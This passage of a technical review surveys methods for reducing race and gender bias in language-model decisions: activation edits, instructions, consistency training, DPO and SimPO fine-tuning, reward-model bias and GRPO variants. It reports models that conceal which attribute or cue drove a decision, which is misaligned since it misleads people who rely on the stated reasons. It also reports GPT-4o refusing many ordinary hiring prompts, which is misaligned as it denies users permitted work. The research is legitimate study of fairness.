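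Models often, but not always, fail to mention the attribute that changed their decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the same collection of résumés. They used a language model to generate a list of features that might affect a decision and to write two versions of each résumé, one with the feature and one without. They then looked for features that changed decisions but were mentioned by the tested model in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

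Every model had at least one such hidden preference for women or Black applicants, ranging from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. In many other tests, the models mentioned race or gender too often for the preference to count as hidden. But Arcuschin and colleagues also counted statements that gender was "not a factor", so a mention did not necessarily acknowledge the preference.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

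Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. A language model represents each input token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, that each layer updates. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations. If gender has such a direction, activations from prompts about men lie further along it, on average, than those from prompts about women.

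Their method, affine concept editing, removes differences along such a direction while the model is running. They used prompts based on the DiscrimEval scenarios to find one direction for race and one for gender in every layer. For race, the steps are:

1. Run the model on prompts about white people and prompts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
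2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation across activations, so that numbers that always vary a lot do not dominate. Scale the result to length 1 and call it $u$, the race direction.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right)$$

4. When the model processes a new prompt, move each activation $v$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint:

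$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The model makes the corresponding correction for gender at the same time, for every token and in every layer. Its weights stay the same.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1. The average is $(8, 9)$ for white applicants and $(2, 1)$ for Black applicants. The difference is $(6, 8)$, which has length 10, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The averages lie at 12 and 2 along this direction, and the midpoint is $b = 7$.

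Suppose the same résumé is submitted under two names. With a white name, its activation is $(9, 7)$, which lies at $0.6 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 7 = 11$ along $u$. This is 4 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts $4u = (2.4, 3.2)$ and leaves $(6.6, 3.8)$. With a Black name, the activation is $(6, 3)$, which lies at 6, or 1 below the midpoint, so the edit adds $u$ and also gives $(6.6, 3.8)$. The rest of the model receives the same numbers for both names, so it must treat the applicants the same.

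The two activations match exactly after the edit because they differed only along $u$. The edit does not change anything at right angles to $u$, so it preserves the information about qualifications stored there, along with any information about race that $u$ does not capture. It also erases any information about qualifications that the model stores along $u$.

A simpler method removes the whole component along $u$, which moves every activation to 0 along $u$ instead of to the midpoint. In the example, this would turn $(9, 7)$ into $(2.4, -1.8)$. Its new position along $u$, 0, is outside the range between the two group averages, 2 and 12. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on Google's Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

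### What the edit achieved

The edit reduced the gaps in realistic prompts to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and always to less than 2.5. The race and gender directions came from short invented scenarios, but the reduction carried over to real résumés and to prompts with company details.

The edit also worked when colleges, rather than names, signaled race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signaled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signaled a white one. The models favored applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but if the models had been reacting only to those differences, a correction for race would probably not have worked so well.

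The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last two columns give the share of applicants the model accepted in the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
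| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The losses on MMLU ranged from 0.10 to 3.71 points. Acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompts, but by much more with the realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes mainly to the correction of bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size by raising the lower rate would increase the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient toward everyone, so an employer would have to adjust the threshold again.

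The study reports signed gaps, in which opposite effects cancel, so individual decisions may still have depended on the name more often than these figures suggest. It covers only two racial groups and two genders. Karvonen and Marks did not check for bias by age or disability, although *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of GPT-4o or Claude do not have.

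### An edit that depended on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with an earlier edit. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, invented applicants for college or a job, each in four versions with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white people. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) across an applicant's four versions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over applicants. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two versions and rejects the other two.

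Instructions either increased bias or made the model useless for choosing among applicants. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34. An instruction stressing that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision lowered the score to zero, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant. LLaMA, by contrast, accepted nearly everyone.

For the edit, Nguyen and Tan looked for a whole set of directions, called a subspace, that carries race. They chose it by trial swaps between applicants. If $h_t$ is the activation for one applicant, $h_s$ the activation for another, and $P$ keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, the swap produces

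$$h' = (I - P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

A subspace is good if $h'$ leads to the decision the model would have made for the first applicant with the second one's name. The best subspace for Gemma did this in about 85% of test cases. To debias the model, the researchers then replaced the part inside the subspace with its average over many applicants.

The table gives the results for Gemma. The first two rows use a subspace found on the same task, and the other rows reuse one found on college admissions.

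| Test | Bias score before | Bias score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 55.4% | 60.4% |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Admissions edit, used for hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 65.6% | 69.8% |
| Admissions edit, profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 40.9% | 3.8% |
| Admissions edit, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | 53.6% | 74.1% |

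The edit worked on a new task but not on a new layout, where the profile was a bulleted list and the bias score fell only because the model rejected almost everyone. Replacing the entire activation with an average gave nearly the same score as the last row, so the race subspace was not the reason for that row's improvement. Stating race also reversed the original bias. Gemma had favored white names, but it accepted only 19% of applicants described as white in their profiles, compared with at least 57% in every other group.

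Edits based on smaller internal features have similar limits. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing such features reduced one racial bias involving names by 34.2% with little effect on the model's fluency. Removing them reduced a gender bias involving professions by only 6.1% and harmed fluency much more. The features also had to be found separately for each prompt format.

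Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit transferred better. Their models were four to thirteen times larger. They averaged activations over many kinds of decision, which should cancel out the quirks of any one prompt, while Nguyen and Tan used a single template per task. They also removed one direction per attribute in every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed 500 directions in one layer. Nobody has tested these differences separately.

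### Instructions and name removal in 2026

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared giving the models an instruction with deleting the applicant's name. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and combined each with 12 pairs of male and female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored the applicants from 1 to 10, with all prompts in Japanese.

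Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender completely, and not even infer gender from the name, reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B had a significant gap only after the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

Deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap, which was bound to happen because it made the male and female versions of a résumé identical. This result shows that the software found every name, but not that deleting names would remove bias from real applications, which also contain clubs, hobbies and schools. Models still favored graduates of historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's nameless résumés, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found bias from subtle cultural markers in anonymized résumés across 18 models.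 Deleting names has the same weakness as blindness in toxicity classifiers, which worked only for the words on the list.

GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the prompts in which a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because of its safety rules.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two other instructions in English, using 120 résumés and seven models from 2023 and 2024. One instruction asked the model to explain its answer, and the other asked it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither consistently reduced gender differences in hiring, ratings or pay. Asking for an explanation also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire an applicant.

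For GPT-3.5, the diversity statement seems to have created a bias. When pronouns signaled gender, its hiring decisions showed no significant gender difference without the statement and a very clear one with it. A reference to diversity could act as a request to favor some groups, so the experiment doesn't quite test an instruction to ignore gender. Gerszberg and colleagues also measured bias by p-values, which indicate the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size.

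Newer models still respond inconsistently to fairness instructions. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested one on salary estimates for people in India, with prompts in English and in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The instruction reduced bias in many models but increased it in some, including GLM 5.1, which became more biased in both languages.

### Internal edits and newer models

Nobody seems to have directly repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit on newer models. The closest study is *GGSS* (2026), which uses a different internal edit on models that read both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-4B. The edit reduced bias in all four models tested, while an instruction to ignore race and gender had mixed results and sometimes increased bias. The edited Qwen model could still recognize the attributes. With the race edit on, its accuracy at recognizing gender fell only from 97.5% to 96.3%. These results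 support internal editing in general, but they come from small models and questions about images.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was Black or white. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew with each layer up to the second-to-last.

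To see whether this difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers. This reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. In Gemma, shifting white applicants' activations toward those of Black applicants had a strong effect, while the opposite shift had little. The reverse was true in Qwen2.5.

The experiment shows that these models carry information about race that can change a decision if something amplifies it. It does not show that they discriminate in normal use, because an ordinary name never causes a change 40 times its usual size. Prompts can apparently amplify this information too. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model repeatedly revise the mortgage prompt, which produced wordings that contained no instruction to discriminate but led to significant bias against Black applicants. This fits Karvonen and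 Marks's finding that a model can pass a simple test and fail once the prompt changes.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in hiring. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but the models' internal representations of expertise differed clearly.

The newest models may need less correction. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), changing applicants' demographic details had no significant effect on how GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol scored or ranked them. It altered the shortlist no more than rerunning the same prompt did. According to the study, this does not prove the models are unbiased, because so much random variation between runs can hide a small effect.

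## Fine-tuning on matched prompts without erasing relevant differences, 2024 to 2026

Developers who can fine-tune a language model can train it to answer a prompt that reveals someone's gender or race as it would answer the same prompt without that information. They don't have to rely on instructions or internal edits.

### Learning from the model's own neutral answers

The idea comes from work on cues that have nothing to do with gender or race. If a user writes that the answer is probably B, a model often picks B and gives plausible reasons for it without mentioning the suggestion. GPT-3.5, for example, reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but after a hint toward the other answer it argued that the oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, reduced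 this effect with consistency training, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any cue, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion, that points to a randomly chosen answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the cue.

If $x$ is the question, $c$ the cue and $y_0$ the recorded response, training minimizes

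$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x, c)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to a response. Nobody has to know the correct answer. The cue points to a random answer because a model that saw only misleading suggestions could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, when it should learn to ignore the suggestion.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples, all with a user's suggestion as the cue, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on new kinds of questions and on eight other cues. They gave a control model the same amount of extra training on its own answers to questions without cues. The table shows how much more often each model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it instead shows how often each model changed its answer.

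| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect on untrained cues fell by 16 points on average, but the control accounts for 5 of those. The training also did not make the model more consistent when the researchers only reworded a question. A developer who trains a model to ignore one cue therefore can't assume that it will ignore others, such as names.

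Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have become slightly too likely to disregard what users write.

### Direct preference optimization

Consistency training gives the model only a response to imitate. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also gives it a response to avoid. Earlier methods used such pairs to train a reward model, which scores another model's responses and so steers its training, but DPO skips this step and trains on the pairs directly. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response to a prompt $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the model from before training. In the form that *BiasGuard* (2025) gives, the loss is

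$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its original version. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If the preferred response becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. It also falls to 0.49 if the preferred response becomes a tenth as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making both responses less likely, and the model may end up giving some third, unwanted response.

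### Medical questions with a teacher

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. They started from about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, and built a preference pair from each:

1. Have a stronger model, Google's Gemini, answer the neutral question.
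2. Add a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question.
3. Have the model in training answer the new question twice.
4. Prefer whichever answer is closer in meaning to Gemini's, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings.

They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference copy. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

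where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win.

The researchers tested the models on other sets of patient cases, changing only the patient's gender and race. In one set, the models answered whether to order a scan. Before fine-tuning, the probability that OpenBioLLM, a medical model, would answer yes differed by more than 15 percentage points between at least two groups in six of ten cases, and by 35 points in the worst case. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 each had gaps above 15 points in two cases. No group did significantly worse across all the cases, so the large gaps in individual cases had no consistent direction.

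Training reduced the average gap for all four models on scans, referrals to specialists and pain medication, though Poulain and colleagues show the sizes of the remaining gaps only in charts. Before training, the medical model Meditron showed statistically significant differences in three combinations of pain type and prompting style. Afterward, it showed none. OpenBioLLM's answers about emergency patients, such as whether a patient was exaggerating pain, had differed significantly between most pairs of groups. These differences also shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Accuracy on 500 biomedical research questions did not fall noticeably.

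Both candidate answers in a pair may be equally fair, so it is unclear why preferring the one closer to Gemini's should reduce bias. The method worked almost as well when each model served as its own teacher, so copying a better model seems unlikely to be the full explanation. The study has no control like the one Chua and colleagues used, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on medical answers in general.

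### Ratings of teachers

Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, had models rate teachers from transcripts of American math lessons. They added either a favorable or an unfavorable version of a sentence about the teacher that should not change the rating of the lesson, then averaged the signed differences between the two ratings.

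Even recent models showed large differences. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated instructional support 1.48 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the teacher had taken graduate courses in mathematics and teaching than when the teacher had taken none. All seven models tested gave ratings 0.10 to 0.63 points lower when the teacher was a white woman than when the teacher was a Black man. Instructing the models to consider only relevant information did not reliably help.

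Nam and Demszky then trained four small models with a method they call Debiasing-DPO. The preferred response $y_0$ is the model's own reasoning and rating without the added sentence $c$, and the rejected response $y_c$ is what it produced with that sentence. The loss has a second part that rewards the model for predicting the rating $y^*$ that human experts gave:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x, c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x, c)}\right) - 0.1\,\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

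The second part prevents a failure that occurred with simpler versions of DPO, which trained on ratings alone, without reasoning or the experts' part of the loss. These versions usually reduced the gap to zero, but most of the resulting models gave every lesson the same rating, and the others gave ratings almost unrelated to the experts'. Training only on expert ratings, by contrast, left the gap about the same in three models and increased it from 0.23 to 1.20 in Llama 3.1 8B.

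The only cues in Debiasing-DPO's training data were sentences about the teacher's experience. The table gives the difference in ratings of instructional support before and after training, for new sentences about experience and for three other kinds of cue. In the last column, the user states a very high or very low rating of their own.

| Model | Experience (trained) | Formal education | Race and gender | User's own rating |
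| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 → 0.05 | 1.17 → 0.39 | −0.47 → −0.07 | 1.22 → 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.47 → 0.04 | 0.94 → 0.16 | −0.11 → −0.24 | 3.22 → 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.79 → 0.15 | 0.94 → 0.12 | −0.46 → −0.01 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.00 | −0.11 → 0.04 | 1.32 → 0.50 |

The gap for experience fell by 84% on average, and much of the gain carried over to formal education. For race and gender, the gap shrank in three models but more than doubled in the fourth. Two of the four models became more sensitive to the user's own rating. Nam and Demszky suggest that experience and education both affect ratings by making the teacher seem competent, while the other cues work differently. If so, a developer who wants to reduce the race and gender gaps has to train on those cues directly.

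Even that may not be enough, because the attributes can interact. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) used DPO to reduce gender bias in three models and then tested them on nine sensitive attributes. Overall scores improved, but closer analysis showed "noticeable bias spillover", in which training on one attribute worsens disparities in others.

Nam and Demszky also report that the models' agreement with expert rankings improved by 52% on average, mostly because of Llama 3.1 8B, whose rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.08 to 0.21. The other three models' correlations rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, and no model's exceeded 0.23, so these models still evaluate teaching poorly.

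### When the neutral answer is missing or bad

All three methods assume that a neutral prompt exists and that the model answers it well, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. The first assumption fails in Chua and colleagues' experiment on the order of options. They asked the model which of two responses was better, and it changed its answer about half the time when they swapped the order. Any prompt has to list one response first, so there is no neutral version to learn from, and training on other cues did not help. Gender can cause the same problem in Spanish, where the usual words for "the engineer" indicate the engineer's gender.

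The second assumption can fail when removing the attribute makes a prompt look strange. GPT-4o, for example, refused many hiring prompts that had a placeholder instead of a name. A model trained to reproduce its neutral answers to such prompts would learn to refuse prompts about named applicants too. The assumption also failed, less severely, for the small models that rated teachers. Their ratings agreed little with those of experts even without a cue, which is why Nam and Demszky needed the expert ratings.

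Imitating a neutral answer too closely can also remove harmless differences. A model should still be able to use "she" for a female patient, even if the neutral answer used "they".

### Questions that need different answers

The main objection to this kind of training is that the attribute is sometimes relevant, as in the asymmetric counterfactuals that had caused problems for toxicity classifiers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that tests of language models have mostly ignored such cases. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 treated differences between groups as bias, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring groups altogether. DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues' set of decisions, includes whether to go on a date with someone, and counts an answer that depends on the person's age or gender as discrimination.

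Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of eight sets with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them the same in the other half. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups face persecution in a country or when American law permits different treatment. The other four concern value judgments, such as which of two stereotypes would do more harm or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. For the legal set, a researcher on the team with legal training collected 66 situations from case law, and the team reworded each about 15 times.

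In one legal question, a clothing store forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The model must choose which item the store might refuse to let a job applicant wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. A model that has learned to treat everyone's headwear the same will get this wrong.

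The benchmark has two measures. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, $N$ the number on which it should, and $W$ the number on which it picks a group although the two deserve the same treatment. Then

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is $600/1{,}000 = 0.6$, and its contextual awareness is $600/800 = 0.75$. Guessing would score one third on both. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero, even though its flip rate in a paired test would also be zero.

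Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked the fairest on two older benchmarks, with scores of 0.95 or more out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on either new measure. Models with more general knowledge had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added four debiasing instructions from earlier studies to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and most on the questions about values. The exception was asylum, where the instructions may have made models more likely to say that one of the groups had a case. Some factual answers also became wrong. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but after the instruction it answered that neither men nor women were. Instructions to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered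 contextual awareness.

One of the four, which had worked well on Claude 2, forbids the model to consider protected characteristics. A model that obeys it must ignore religion in the hijab question, so the wrong answer partly reflects obedience and not a lack of knowledge. The result is still a warning for any company that adds such an instruction to every prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so the result is less direct evidence about it, but training a model to ignore an attribute everywhere would carry the same risk.

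The questions about values also depend on the researchers' views. One set assumes that a harmful stereotype is worse when applied to a group it usually targets than to another group, and another set assumes that some groups deserve extra recruitment efforts. Someone who rejects these assumptions would not consider a low score on those sets a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, advise against averaging the eight sets, and let users choose the ones that fit their purpose.

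### Who decides which differences matter

A developer can respond to the objection by labeling whether the attribute is relevant in each pair before training, and requiring the same answer only where it is irrelevant. Poulain and colleagues recommend this kind of check for medical questions, such as those about pregnancy. Demir and colleagues labeled a whole data set this way, with a third label for pairs where either kind of answer is acceptable.

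People have to decide when gender or race matters, because the training is supposed to correct how the model makes this distinction. Specialists should answer the factual questions, such as an employment lawyer for a question about the hijab or a doctor for one about a drug that affects men and women differently. No specialist can settle whether a company should make extra efforts to recruit Black managers. Whoever is responsible for the system has to choose, and should publish the choice so that the people it affects can dispute it. Demir and colleagues developed their labeling rules with domain experts and still call the labels contestable.

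Even with correct labels, training can affect pairs it wasn't meant to change. The penalty that Garg and colleagues applied only to harmless comments also removed most of the gap on toxic ones. A developer therefore needs to test the trained model both on pairs whose answers should match and on pairs whose answers should still differ.

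## Reinforcement learning that compares answers across groups, 2025 to 2026

Unlike consistency training and similar methods, reinforcement learning doesn't need a neutral answer for the model to imitate. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In October 2026, Demir and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on both versions of a matched pair at once, comparing the scores of the answers to each version. But the reward model's scores may themselves depend on race and gender, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then teach a model to answer the two versions differently.

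### Reward models that react to identity

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score a reward model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which people preferred one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Only the difference between two scores under the same prompt affects this loss. A reward model could add 100 points to every answer to one prompt and fit the data equally well, so a 6 under one prompt need not mean a better answer than a 5 under another.

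Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested whether a statement of identity changes a reward model's preferences. They made two copies of an answer, began one with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man.", and recorded which copy the reward model preferred. Without bias, each copy should be preferred about half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the "I am a woman." copy 90% of the time. It preferred that copy to one with no statement 98.8% of the time.

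Since the copies are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference could decide nearly every comparison. A second test shows that the preference was larger than that. The reward model normally agreed with Reddit's voters 79% of the time about which of two different answers was better. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered agreement by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." instead lowered it by 15.

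The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit advice favored women over men and usually Black people over white people. Those trained on an Anthropic data set of machine-written answers preferred no statement of identity, and tended to favor "I am white." over "I am black." The underlying language models had quite different preferences before this training and similar ones after it, which suggests that most of the bias came from the data.

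Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias with a form of counterfactual data augmentation. They added three copies of each training example in which randomly chosen statements preceded the two answers, and kept the original preference. The statements then had much less effect on which answer won, and accuracy hardly changed. Training with racial statements also reduced the effect of gender statements, though less than training with gender statements did.

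In these tests, the person giving the advice states an identity. The tests don't measure how a reward model's scores change with the identity of the person asking, which matters more for a chatbot.

### Group relative policy optimization

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to improve a language model's mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional model, often about as large as the language model, to estimate how high a score to expect. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

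1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1, \dots, y_G$.
2. The reward model gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

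In full, training maximizes the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\left\{\min\left[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right\}$$

$\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of the answer's $t$-th token divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ (for example, 20%) in one round. The last term penalizes moving far from a fixed copy of the model.

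Suppose three answers score 4, 5 and 9. Their average is 6 and their standard deviation is about 2.16, so $\hat{A}$ is −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If the reward model had scored all three answers 0.24 higher, the average would also have been 0.24 higher, and $\hat{A}$ would be the same.

### Identical answers with different scores

Demir and colleagues tested the reward model Skywork on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person they mention, often the user. In one pair, a white person and a Black person ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept the answers that contained no racial or gendered words and had Skywork score each one as a reply to both prompts in the pair.

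The table shows how much higher the average score was under the white or male version.

| | All answers | Answers to the white or male version | Answers to the Black or female version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Since the answer was the same each time, the difference in score can only come from the prompt. Part of the difference is a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts. The rest is a bonus each answer gets when it is scored with the prompt it responds to. This bonus is half the difference between the last two columns, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

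Two answers that follow the racial averages exactly illustrate how the two parts affect training. The model wrote answer W for a white user and answer B for a Black user.

| | Score under the white prompt | Score under the Black prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer W | 5.33 | 5.00 |
| Answer B | 5.24 | 5.09 |

GRPO only compares scores within a column, so the constant advantage for the white prompt has no effect. But W scores 0.09 higher than B under the white prompt and 0.09 lower under the Black prompt. GRPO therefore trains the model to give W to white users and B to Black users, even if the question calls for the same advice. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies a difference as small as 0.09 when the answers in a group are otherwise about equally good.

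The test may also understate the bonus because it excludes answers that mention the person's race or gender, which are the most obviously tailored.

### Four ways to connect the two groups

Ordinary GRPO never compares answers to one prompt in a matched pair with answers to the other, so Demir and colleagues tried four objectives that do. In these objectives, $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers to them.

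Response matching compares the model's word choices. At each point in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Let $q_t$ be these probabilities under $x$, and $q_t'$ the probabilities under $x'$ after the same beginning of an answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \bar{D}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $q_t$ and $q_t'$, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. This penalty resembles the logit pairing that Garg and colleagues used for toxicity classifiers, applied to every token. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "she" instead of "he".

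Reward symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average:

$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\right]$$

The function $\tau$ rewrites an answer to fit the other prompt by swapping words such as "she" and "he" or "black" and "white". It uses fixed rules, which leave quotations and phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged but cannot swap names. In the savings example, W and B both average 5.165, so neither gets a bonus for being tailored. But averaging does not itself penalize inconsistency. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

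Reward expectation matching compares the average scores of the two groups of answers. If $\mu$ is the average score the model's answers to $x$ would get, and $\mu'$ the average for $x'$, the aim is to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

The gradient of this expression is $(\mu - \mu')(\nabla\mu - \nabla\mu')$, so training lowers the average of the group that is ahead and raises the other. GRPO needs a number for each answer, and the researchers derive one from the gradient:

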